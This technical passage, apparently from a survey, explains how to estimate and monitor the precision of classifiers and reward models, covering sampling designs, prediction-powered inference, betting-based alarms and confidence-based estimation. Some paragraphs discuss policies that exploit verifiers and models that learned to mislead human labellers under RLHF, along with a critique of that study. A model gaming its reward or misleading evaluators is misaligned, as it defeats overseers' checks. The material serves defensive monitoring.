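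A poor choice of groups wastes labels but doesn't bias the result. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this point about grouping online comments by a classifier's score before sampling them. Even an inaccurate classifier is safe to use to form the groups, because a person still decides whether each sampled comment breaks the rules.

Importance sampling gives each item its own chance of selection, based on how likely it is to be an error. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, first divide the items into groups and allocate labels to each group in proportion to its size. Within each group, they favour items according to a proxy for error, such as the classifier's uncertainty. They then weight each error they find according to how much the sampling plan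 favoured that item.

They tested this at Amazon on a classifier with an error rate of 0.44 per cent over 342,035 items. With 500 labels, the combined method had less than a sixth of the mean squared error of plain random sampling, which would have needed about 3,200 labels to match it. Grouping alone was 2.6 times as efficient as random sampling, and importance sampling alone was 4.2 times as efficient. The advantage was much smaller where errors were common, at 1.4 times on a credit dataset with an error rate of 19 per cent. On a small breast-cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because its proxy predicted the errors poorly. Adaptive versions, which use early labels to decide where to sample next, did better still on images of handwritten digits.

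These gains are for misclassifications of every kind, and out-of-distribution false positives may be harder to find this way. A policy that has learned to exploit a verifier produces wrong answers with high scores, and a sampling plan that favours uncertain items will rarely pick them. When it does pick one, that item gets a very large weight and the estimate changes sharply. Drawing half of the labels at random guards against this. No item then has more than twice the weight it would have in a plain random sample, and high-scoring mistakes still have a reasonable chance of being picked.

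### Why rejected items need labels too

Labels on accepted items, even combined with the acceptance rate, can't always show whether precision fell because good items became rarer or because the model got worse. The table first shows a filter that receives 10,000 items, then two possible explanations for the same later audit.

| | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Good rejected | Bad rejected | Precision | False-positive rate |
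|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5,400 | 200 | 600 | 3,800 | 96% | 5% |
| Base rate fell from 60% to 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 200 | 7,600 | 82% | 5% |
| Model got worse, base rate still 60% | 1,800 | 400 | 4,200 | 3,600 | 82% | 10% |

The accepted items are the same in the last two rows, but the rejected ones are very different. A random sample of 100 rejected items would contain about 3 good ones in the first case and 54 in the second. With A for the acceptance rate, P for precision and G for the share of rejected items that are good,

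false-positive rate = A(1 − P) / (A(1 − P) + (1 − A)(1 − G))

The two causes call for different repairs. If the base rate has fallen, the developer can raise the threshold or find a better source of items. If the false-positive rate has risen, the model probably needs new training data.

*RARE* (2026) used a language model to filter material for a test of search systems. Eight researchers then checked 120 passed and 120 failed items from each of two filtering stages. At the first stage, 112 of the 120 passed items were good, a precision of 93 per cent. The published precision of 57.5 per cent is instead the share of failed items that deserved to fail. The published recall of 89.6 per cent, which implies that the filter let through about 10 per cent of bad items, assumes that passes and fails are equally common. If the filter actually passed 90 per cent of items, the same counts would mean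 that it let through about half of the bad ones.

Checking items on only one side of a classifier's decision can give a badly misleading error rate. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an algorithm flagged 11 per cent of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, as possibly mislabelled. Reviewers confirmed enough of these errors to give a rate of 6 per cent for the whole set. Experts also checked a sample of unflagged photographs and found about 16 per cent mislabelled, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20 per cent.

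*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a classifier to find harmful documents in training data, so the "accepted" items here are the flagged ones. Claude Opus 4.6 re-rated 975 documents that the classifier had called severe, the highest of six levels, and agreed on only 2.7 per cent, though some of the others may have been harmful at a lower level. The developers kept a low threshold anyway, because a wrongly flagged document only received an unnecessary safety commentary, while a missed harmful document received none. That reasoning is sensible, but auditing flagged documents couldn't show how many harmful ones the low threshold still missed.

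### Correcting cheap labels with a few human ones

People are slow and expensive, while a language model can label every accepted item. Its labels are biased, though, and labelling more items doesn't remove the bias. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small human-labelled sample to measure the bias and correct for it:

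bad share = judge's share overall + (people's share − judge's share on the human-labelled part)

Suppose an automated judge labels 4 per cent of 20,000 accepted items as bad. People also label a random sample of 300 of these items. In the sample, the judge flags 3 per cent as bad and people flag 7 per cent. The judge's figure for the sample is 4 points too low, so the estimate for all the items is 4 + (7 − 3) = 8 per cent.

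How much the judge helps depends on how closely its flags match the human labels. In the sample of 300, the judge flagged 9 items and people found 21 bad. If all 9 were among the 21, the margin of error on the estimate is about 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 using the human labels alone. Reaching 2.2 points without the judge would take about 500 human labels. If only 3 of the 9 were among the 21, the margin is 3.2 points, and the auditors would do better to ignore the judge.

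*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting how much the judge counts:

bad share = people's share + λ × (judge's share overall − judge's share on the human-labelled part)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. For the poor judge above, the best λ is about 0.27, which gives an estimate of 7.3 per cent with a margin of 2.8 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no method can improve on PPI++ at its best λ without further assumptions.

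According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), this works even with an inaccurate judge, provided the human-labelled items are a random sample and the human labels are good. In one of its worked examples, a judge's scores showed no difference between two versions of a writing tool because the judge's bias towards certain lengths affected one version more than the other. After the correction, one version was clearly better.

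An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, works from the judge's error rates instead. If the judge flags a share c of truly bad items and a share f of good ones, then

bad share = (judge's share − f) / (c − f)

The denominator is Youden's index, J in the previous section. Auditors can save labels by measuring c and f once and reusing them, as long as the two rates don't change.

The judge's error rates may not hold for long. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judge mark biology answers from two language models, and J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Reusing one model's error rates for the other can produce a confident result in the wrong direction, and this happened in one of the two subjects Fiedler examined in detail. The same problem can arise when a scoring model's inputs are changing. The judge may also accept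 a new kind of false positive, and error rates measured on last month's items won't reflect that, so the human-labelled part has to come from the items the model is accepting now.

Adding a judge's labels to human labels can also raise an alarm earlier, though not always by much. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored a language model that began to receive harder questions in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. At each step they had one human label and 15 labels from a judge. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone and at about step 500 with the judge's labels added. With the strongest judge and an adjustable λ, it came at step 450.

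### When the labels are wrong

All these estimates treat the human label as the truth, but labellers are often shown a model's output, which can bias their labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in conversations about public health and local issues, some with a language model's suggestions on screen. People who saw the suggestions mostly adopted them and didn't work any faster. The model then scored significantly higher when tested against their labels. In an audit, the same effect would lead labellers to mark some false positives as correct.

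Automated judges also need to be shielded from earlier verdicts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), language models re-judged items whose correct labels were known. Telling them about an earlier, wrong verdict prevented 48 per cent of the corrections they would otherwise have made and turned about 10 per cent of their correct judgements into wrong ones.

Labellers also miss a larger share of bad items when those items are rare, as when 95 per cent of the accepted items are good. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) confirmed this effect and found that a majority vote doesn't always help. In one of its experiments, where only 10 per cent of items were targets, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets, and adding more votes raised the miss rate. This is expected when labellers miss most targets. If each of five labellers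 independently misses a bad item 60 per cent of the time, the majority misses it 68 per cent of the time. Mixing in rejected items helps here too, because it makes bad items less rare. Auditors can also add items they already know to be bad, measure what share the labellers catch, and correct the precision estimate with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

That correction fails if the new false positives are more convincing than the planted ones. A reward model learns from human choices, so an answer that exploits it may appeal to human labellers for the same reasons. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models against reward models and then had people judge the answers under a time limit. On questions about long stories, people accepted 41 per cent of the models' wrong answers before this training and 65 per cent after it. On programming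 tasks, the rate rose by 18 percentage points.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts, describes serious flaws in the experiment. The reward models never saw the stories, and the policy saw versions so short that nearly nine in ten lacked the information needed to answer. Training could therefore reward little except persuasiveness. When the critics fixed this in one of the setups and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the human study. The original figures still show that people can be much worse at judging the outputs of a trained policy, but not that ordinary training usually has this effect.

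Even so, the original figures illustrate how such a change would affect an audit. Suppose true precision falls from 80 to 75 per cent while the labellers' acceptance of wrong answers rises from 41 to 65 per cent, and they always recognise correct answers. The audited precision would rise from 88 to 91 per cent. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would prediction-powered inference, because it would correct the judge using labels with the same mistakes. Auditors need better labels, such as those from experts without a time limit or from a program that can check the answer. Even a small number of these would show how often the ordinary labellers accept wrong answers.

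### When the labels are late

A labelled sample measures precision at the time the model accepted the items. If a filter accepts 50,000 pages a day and labels take ten days, it will have accepted another half a million pages by the time the first bad result arrives. Delay is worse in reinforcement learning because the policy keeps changing. In the previous section's invented training run, auditors whose labels took 18 steps to arrive would still have reported a precision of 93 per cent at step 38, when the actual precision was 46 per cent.

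The labels that arrive first may also be unrepresentative. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of content moderation at Facebook, selects items for human checking partly based on their view counts. Under such a rule, labels for unpopular posts arrive late or never. Labels for easy items may also arrive sooner than labels for hard ones, which makes precision look better at first than it will later.

Auditors can avoid mixing a model's old and new behaviour by grouping labels by the date of acceptance rather than the date of labelling. They can also report the range of precision that is possible given the missing labels. If 240 of 300 sampled items have been labelled and 12 of those are bad, precision among the labelled items is 95 per cent. Precision for the full sample could be between 76 per cent, if all 60 remaining items are bad, and 96 per cent, if they are all good. Labelling a smaller sample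 completely within a day may therefore be more useful than starting a larger one that takes weeks to finish.

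## Alarms that stay valid when checked after every label

An audit measures precision once, but a filter in daily use needs a monitor that can raise an alarm at any time. The obvious method is to repeat an ordinary statistical test as labels arrive and raise an alarm the first time the filter fails, but this makes a false alarm more likely with every test. If the filter's error rate is exactly at the permitted limit, each 5 per cent test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A team that tests a fresh batch of labels every week therefore has a 51 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within 14 weeks (1 − 0.95^14), and a 93 per cent chance within a year.

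Pooling all the labels collected so far delays false alarms, but one is still certain eventually if monitoring never stops. The weekly tests then share most of their data, so their errors tend to coincide. But once the number of labels has grown a hundredfold, 99 per cent of the data are new, and the test has an almost independent chance of raising a false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated yes-or-no outcomes with a known average and calculated an ordinary lower bound on that average, with a permitted error rate of 10 per cent. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. But when they rechecked it as the outcomes came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10 per cent.

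One repair is to divide the error budget among the checks. A team could allow 2.5 per cent for the first check, 1.25 for the second and so on, so the total never exceeds 5 per cent. But the later tests become so strict that the bound stops tightening as labels accumulate. Reducing the allowance more slowly, in proportion to 1/i² at the i-th check, avoids this. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, it still gave a looser bound than the betting method below at every sample size.

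### Betting against an acceptable error rate

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one after each label, that satisfies

P(C_t contains the true value for every t) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 5 per cent, there is a 95 per cent chance that all the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95 per cent interval has that chance of containing it only at a sample size chosen beforehand.

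Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct confidence sequences from imaginary bets. Suppose a team wants to know whether at most 5 per cent of accepted items are bad. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against this hypothesis. Each label multiplies the wealth by

1 + L(x − 0.05)

where x is 1 for a bad item and 0 for a good one, and L is the size of the bet. L can be anything from 0 up to just under 20, the point at which one good item would wipe the gambler out. With L = 2, a bad item multiplies the wealth by 2.9 and a good item multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 5 per cent of items are bad, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the game is fair. If fewer are bad, the odds are against the gambler.

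*Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often luck alone can make such a gambler rich:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A gambler who starts with 1 unit, never goes into debt and never has the odds in their favour has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The odds are never favourable, so average wealth can't rise above 1. If the chance of reaching 20 is p, average wealth is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20.

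The monitor therefore sounds an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If the true share of bad items never exceeds 5 per cent, the chance that the monitor ever sounds a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however often anyone checks the wealth.

How fast the monitor detects a real failure depends on the typical growth of the wealth. If a share p of accepted items is bad, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

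g = p ln(2.9) + (1 − p) ln(0.9)

per label when L = 2, and an alarm takes roughly ln(20) / g labels. The table compares this bet with a smaller one.

| True share of bad items | Labels to an alarm, L = 2 | Labels to an alarm, L = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks |
| 8% | wealth shrinks | about 370 |
| 15% | about 43 | about 69 |
| 25% | about 16 | about 32 |

When 8 per cent of items are bad, the hypothesis is false, but the larger bet still usually loses because it stakes too much on each item. About ten good items cancel the gain from one bad item, and at this rate there are 11.5 good items for every bad one.

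For a given suspected rate, the best bet sets each multiplier to the label's probability at that rate divided by its probability at the permitted rate. If the suspected rate is 8 per cent and the permitted rate is 5 per cent, the multipliers are 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 for a bad item and 0.92/0.95 = 0.97 for a good one, which gives L = 0.63. Even this bet needs about 370 labels, because 8 and 5 per cent are hard to tell apart.

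### Bets that adapt

Nobody knows the true rate in advance, but the gambler can change the bet after every label. Ville's inequality still holds as long as the gambler fixes each bet before seeing the label it applies to. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adapt a rule from the communications researcher John Kelly, choosing the bet that would have made wealth grow fastest on the labels so far. A simpler formula comes close:

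L = (m − 0.05) / (v + (m − 0.05)²)

Here m is the average of the past labels and v is their variance. If m is below 5 per cent, the gambler bets nothing. If m is 8 per cent, the formula gives a bet of 0.40, which is smaller than the ideal 0.63 and needs about 415 labels.

The gambler can also split the initial stake between several bets. With half on L = 2 and half on L = 0.63, the combined wealth reaches 20 after about 49 labels at a true rate of 15 per cent and about 457 at 8 per cent. This is somewhat slower than placing the whole stake on the better bet for each rate, but the gambler does not have to guess which rate applies.

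The monitor can build a confidence sequence by playing one of these games against every possible rate, not just 5 per cent. The interval consists of the rates at which the gambler's wealth hasn't yet reached 20. Its lower end puts a minimum on how bad the failure is, which a single alarm can't do.

The protection against false alarms holds even when labels are dependent and inputs change over time. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that it holds even against an adversary who sees each bet before choosing how the next item will be generated, provided the adversary keeps to the hypothesised average. This matters when a policy is learning from the scoring model, because each batch of outputs then depends on earlier scores. Detection has no matching guarantee, and a policy whose error rate stays only slightly above the limit can go unnoticed for hundreds of labels.

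### Comparing performance before and after deployment

A fixed limit such as 5 per cent isn't always available. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead compare a model's performance in use with its performance on held-out data from before deployment. They call the average loss the *risk*, where the loss for each item can be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, or any other score within known limits. The *source risk* is the risk on the labelled distribution, and the *running risk* is the average risk over everything since deployment. Their monitor raises an alarm when

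lower bound on running risk > upper bound on source risk + tolerance

The team measures the source risk only once, so an ordinary upper bound is enough. The lower bound on the running risk needs a confidence sequence, because the monitor recalculates it continually. If the upper bound has a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong and the lower bound has a 2.5 per cent chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent.

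Because of the tolerance, the monitor ignores input changes that do little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on a network trained to read handwritten digits, using images with different kinds of distortion. Only shifting the digits sideways consistently set off the alarm, even though that change looks harmless to people. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs of objects, and only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm. A detector that responded to any change in the inputs would have raised an alarm for every distortion and every level of fog.

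The choice of confidence sequence depends on whether the team expects the error rate to stay constant after deployment. The betting version of the lower bound assumes a constant rate, which may differ from the rate before deployment. When the rate drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use an empirical-Bernstein bound, which covers the running average. The simpler betting test against a fixed limit remains valid under drift because its hypothesis is that the rate never exceeds the limit.

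### Adding machine labels to the monitor

Zhang and colleagues extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule in a method called prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM). At each step, PPRM estimates the current risk from many machine labels and corrects the estimate with a few human labels, as in prediction-powered inference. It then averages these estimates over time and applies the alarm rule. The protection against false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the machine labels are.

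Zhang and colleagues also tried PPRM on images, with the same mix of human and machine labels. They monitored a small classifier while gradually adding noise to its inputs, and used a larger classifier to supply the machine labels. The table shows the result beside the one for question answering.

| Task | Running risk passes the limit | PPRM alarm | Alarm with human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
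| Classifying images | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Answering questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

The machine labels shortened the delay from 200 steps to 160 in the first task and from 250 to 220 in the second. A method that uses no human labels after deployment raised no alarm in the image test. It relies on an assumption about how often its substitutes for real labels are wrong, which is hard to check without real labels.

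The gain is modest partly because the correction widens the range of possible estimates. With full weight on the machine labels, the estimate for a single step can fall anywhere between −1 and 2. PPRM has to compress this range to between 0 and 1, which also cuts the gap between the error rate and the limit to a third of its size. Machine labels therefore trigger the alarm earlier only if they reduce the noise by more than enough to make up for the smaller gap.

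When Zhang and colleagues used an inaccurate labeller at full weight, PPRM could be slower than human labels alone. A version that adjusts the weight using the previous 60 steps performed about as well as human labels alone.

Zhang and colleagues also allowed these monitors a generous 25 per cent lifetime chance of a false alarm, with 20 points for the data after deployment (δ) and 5 for the source risk. In their simplified analysis, in which the failure is present from the start, the detection delay is proportional to ln(1/δ), so cutting δ from 20 to 5 per cent would nearly double it.

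### Counting errors on accepted items only

Most of these experiments counted every kind of error. To monitor precision, a team should feed the monitor only items that the scoring model accepted and assign a loss of 1 to each bad item and 0 to each good one. The average loss is then the share of accepted items that are bad, or 1 minus precision.

Including the rejected items with a loss of zero would measure bad acceptances as a share of all items rather than of accepted items. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 pages and accepts 1,000, of which 50 are bad. Later it receives another 10,000 and accepts only 500, of which 50 are again bad. The average loss over all pages is 0.5 per cent both times, but precision has fallen from 95 to 90 per cent.

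The source data for Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule must also be accepted items. If 50 of 1,000 accepted items in the held-out set were bad, the source risk is 5 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable losses possible, gives an upper bound of 9.3 per cent with a 2.5 per cent chance of error. An exact binomial calculation gives about 6.5 per cent. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the monitor would raise an alarm only when the lower bound on the running risk passed 11.3 per cent using Hoeffding's bound, or 8.5 per cent using the binomial one. A loose bound on the source risk can therefore prevent the monitor from detecting a substantial decline in performance on new data.

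Monitoring the false-positive rate instead requires a random sample of truly bad items, including ones the scoring model rejected. The loss is 1 for each sampled item the model accepted.

Uneven samples need reweighting here too. In the betting test, each payoff, L(x − 0.05), is multiplied by the item's weight relative to a plain random sample. This lowers the largest permitted bet. If no weight exceeds 2, L has to stay below 10 instead of 20.

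### How a good record delays the alarm

Running risk responds slowly to a failure that begins late. Suppose 5 per cent of the first 1,000 accepted items are bad, and then the rate jumps to 25 per cent. After n more items the running average is

(50 + 0.25n) / (1,000 + n)

which passes 10 per cent only after 333 more items, about 83 of them bad. If the jump came after 10,000 items, it would take 3,333. A lower bound on the average needs longer still.

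Published delays can understate the time between a change and its alarm, because they often start when the running average passes the limit. In Zhang and colleagues' question-answering experiment, the harder questions began at step 200, but the average didn't pass the limit until step 280. The delays measured from step 200 were about 300 steps with PPRM and 330 with human labels alone.

Whether this matters depends on the use. For a filter that is building a dataset, the running average measures contamination across the whole dataset, and a brief rise in false positives may not justify retraining. When a policy is learning from a reward model, thousands of good answers from an earlier version of the policy don't offset the bad ones the current version gives.

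A betting test with a fixed bet has a similar weakness. With L = 2 and 5 per cent of items bad, the gambler's wealth usually falls to almost nothing over 1,000 labels. If the bad-item rate then jumped to 25 per cent, the wealth would take about 266 labels to reach 20, compared with about 16 for a gambler who started betting at the jump.

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, removes the effect of past losses. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. In betting terms, the monitor tops the gambler's wealth up to 1 before any bet where it has fallen lower:

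new wealth = max(1, old wealth) × (1 + L(x − 0.05))

This is equivalent to starting a new gambler at every label and following whichever is richest. The free top-ups make the game favourable, so Ville's inequality no longer applies and a false alarm will eventually occur. The frequency of false alarms is still limited. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Gary Lorden that if each separate test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ labels. An alarm level of 20 therefore guarantees an average of only 20 labels before a false alarm, although the true average can be much longer. Guaranteeing an average of 10,000 labels requires an alarm level of 10,000.

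A windowed rule discards old labels. With a window of 100 labels, the average should pass 10 per cent about 25 labels after the jump. But even when only 5 per cent of items are bad, any given 100 labels have a 1.1 per cent chance of including more than 10 bad ones. Over 10,000 labels, the chance of at least one false alarm is at least 68 per cent.

The table compares these rules for the same jump from 5 to 25 per cent after 1,000 labels. The betting and CUSUM figures use L = 2 and typical growth.

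| Monitor | Labels needed after the jump | False alarms while 5% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Running average passes 10% | 333 | no guarantee |
| Betting test, alarm at 20 | 266 | at most 5% chance, ever |
| Average of last 100 labels passes 10% | 25 | at least 68% chance in 10,000 labels |
| CUSUM, alarm at 20 | 16 | at least 20 labels apart on average |
| CUSUM, alarm at 10,000 | 49 | at least 10,000 labels apart on average |

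A team can detect failures quickly and keep a false-alarm guarantee that never expires by reserving part of the initial stake for later tests. Suppose a new betting test starts every 100 labels, and the k-th test receives 1/(k(k + 1)) of the original unit. These shares never add up to more than 1, so Ville's inequality applies to the tests' combined wealth. The eleventh test starts at label 1,001 with 1/132 of a unit and must multiply it 2,640-fold to reach the alarm threshold of 20. At a 25 per cent error rate, that takes about 42 labels, or somewhat more if the failure begins between two starts.

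Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, compute one confidence sequence forwards from the first label and another backwards from the latest, and raise an alarm when the two no longer overlap. When the method is applied to a deployed model, the expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in risk.

### Testing the current error rate

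*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the betting test to monitor current risk instead of the running average. The hypothesis tested is that the risk has stayed within the limit at every step, so the test can raise an alarm even when the average still looks acceptable. A long period of acceptable risk before the change can still delay the alarm, and the worst-case delay grows with the length of that period. The paper adds a sliding window of recent labels to make the test more responsive.

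One experiment compared this test with a plain average on a detector that flags unfamiliar images. The share of unfamiliar images rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. The experiment monitored about 100 thresholds for the detector, with a 10 per cent limit on the detector's errors and a 10 per cent limit on false alarms, and was repeated 50 times. The table gives each method's average delay and the share of thresholds at which the plain average raised too many false alarms.

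| Labels in the window | Delay, plain average | Thresholds with too many false alarms, plain average | Delay, betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| 200 | 180 | 4% | 355 |
| 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| 10 | 37 | 73% | 394 |

The betting test raised no false alarms at any threshold. The plain average looks much faster with short windows, but Timans and colleagues count an alarm raised before the limit is reached as a negative delay, so premature alarms lower its average delay. Not all of those alarms were early warnings of a real decline. In a separate run with no shift, the 50-label average still raised too many false alarms at 22 per cent of thresholds.

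The guarantee from Ville's inequality still holds if the monitor uses a window of recent labels only to choose the size of the next bet. If the monitor also drops old gains and losses from the wealth, it effectively keeps restarting the test, and false alarms can build up as they do with CUSUM. Timans and colleagues warn that short windows make false alarms more likely, although none occurred in this experiment.

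The guarantee delayed detection less when the failure was severe. In another experiment, almost all the images became unfamiliar at once, and the betting test with a 50-label window took 90 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 104 for the plain average. The results on satellite photographs, where land use had changed over the years, were closer to those for the gradual shift. With a window of 365 labels, the betting test took 239 steps on average, while the plain average took 137 but raised too many false alarms at 3 per cent of thresholds.

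## Using the model's own confidence as a check

All the alarms described so far require fresh labels. Many scoring models also output a probability that each item is good, which a team can collect with no extra work. If a model is well calibrated, so that 90 per cent of the items it scores at 0.9 are good, the team can estimate its precision from the scores alone. But calibration often fails on unfamiliar inputs, where the team most needs a check.

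### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

To measure calibration, a team sorts labelled items into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its items that are good. A *reliability diagram* plots that share against the average score. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the model is overconfident.

The invented example below has 1,000 accepted items from held-out data and 1,000 from new data, with the same scores in both.

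| Score | Items | Average score | Truly good, held-out data | Truly good, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 66% | 60% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 74% | 65% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 300 | 0.85 | 86% | 70% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 95% | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.85 | 85% | 68% |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |share good − average score|

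The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.006 on the held-out data and 0.17 on the new data. Every bin in the new data is overconfident, so the ECE equals the mean score minus the precision (0.85 − 0.68). If some bins were overconfident and others underconfident, their gaps would partly cancel in this difference but not in the ECE.

Small samples exaggerate the ECE, because chance alone creates a gap in every bin. If the labels are spread evenly over ten bins from 0 to 1, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.10 on average with 100 labels and about 0.01 with 10,000.

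### Estimating precision without labels

If 90 per cent of items scored 0.9 are good, and 70 per cent of those scored 0.7, then averaging over all accepted items gives

expected precision = mean score of the accepted items

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) prove in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* that this estimate is unbiased if the model is perfectly calibrated and the score alone decides acceptance. They call the method *confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE).

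CBPE also estimates the number of false positives by adding up each accepted item's chance of being bad, which is 1 − s for an item scored s. For the 1,000 items in the table, the total is 150. Suppose the model also rejected 4,000 items with an average score of 0.1, of which about 3,600 should be bad. The estimated false-positive rate is then 150 / (150 + 3,600), or 4 per cent.

The method also gives a 95 per cent interval for precision, which runs from about 83 to 87 per cent for the 1,000 accepted items. The interval allows for chance but not for miscalibration, so it would be the same for the new data, where precision is actually 68 per cent.

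Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on eight tabular datasets, using samples of 500 items. On data like the training data, its precision estimates were off by at most 1.4 percentage points. On shifted data, the error was about 6 points or less for six of the datasets, 11 for one and 37.5 for another. The largest error was on records from an online tutoring system, where actual precision had fallen from 93 to 51 per cent but CBPE estimated about 89 per cent.

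### Correcting for known overconfidence

Two other estimators use the new scores to adjust the model's measured performance on held-out data. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar et al., 2021) proposed *difference of confidences* (DoC), which assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan et al., 2022) proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which counts the items above a chosen confidence level. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto et al., 2025) adapted both methods, which were designed to estimate accuracy, to estimate precision by applying them only to accepted items.

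Suppose a model accepted ten held-out items with these scores, and eight of the ten were good:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.78, 0.65

The mean score is 90 per cent and precision is 80 per cent. ATC needs a threshold t that 80 per cent of these scores exceed, so t must lie between 0.78 and 0.88. Take t = 0.80. (This is separate from the threshold for accepting an item.) The model then accepts ten new items:

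0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.63

Their mean score is 84 per cent, and six of them exceed 0.80. The three methods give very different estimates.

| Method | Estimated precision | Result | What must be true of the new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBPE | new mean score | 84% | the scores are calibrated |
| DoC | held-out precision − (held-out mean score − new mean score) | 80 − (90 − 84) = 74% | the model is as overconfident as before, on average |
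| ATC | share of new scores above t | 60% | the share above t still equals precision |

Ten items are far too few in practice, but the methods can also disagree on large samples. Guillory and colleagues found that a version of DoC fitted to artificially altered images cut the error in predicting accuracy by 46 per cent on natural changes, such as drawings in place of photographs. Garg and colleagues found that ATC outperformed DoC in most of their tests. When ATC's scores were calibrated on the original data, its accuracy estimates were typically off by less than 5 points on standard image sets and by 7 points on online comments.

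ATC's errors were larger when the new data contained unfamiliar kinds of item, as it would if a new kind of false positive appeared. In one test, Garg and colleagues left some subtypes of each object class out of training. Depending on the dataset, ATC was off by 4 to 10 points on new images of familiar subtypes and by 7 to 18 points on subtypes the model had never seen.

Flühmann and colleagues compared the methods on chest X-rays from different hospitals, and the adapted version of ATC did best overall. CBPE estimated accuracy reasonably well but precision very poorly. The researchers also trained a model on images in which white bars at the sides usually accompanied disease, then made that pairing less common. All the methods detected the resulting drop in performance but underestimated it. None worked well when the share of patients with the disease changed.

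Some of these errors arise because a single correction can't suit every class. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates each predicted class separately and combines several measures of confidence, which reduced estimation error by 43 per cent on real-world classification tasks. But in simulations in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025), the plain average of the confidence scores often beat more complex methods, although the ranking depended heavily on the case.

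### Why no method works for every shift

The same inputs and scores can have different true labels. Suppose a filter receives two kinds of page. It scores one kind 0.9 and accepts it, and scores the other 0.1 and rejects it. The labelled data contains equal numbers of each kind, and the scores are perfectly calibrated on it. The filter then receives 1,000 new pages, of which 260 are the kind it accepts. The table gives three possible explanations.

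| What changed | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Good rejected | Bad rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of pages, with each kind as good as before | 234 | 26 | 74 | 666 | 90% |
| The base rate, which fell from 50% to 20% | 180 | 80 | 20 | 720 | 69% |
| The standard for a good page | 52 | 208 | 74 | 666 | 20% |

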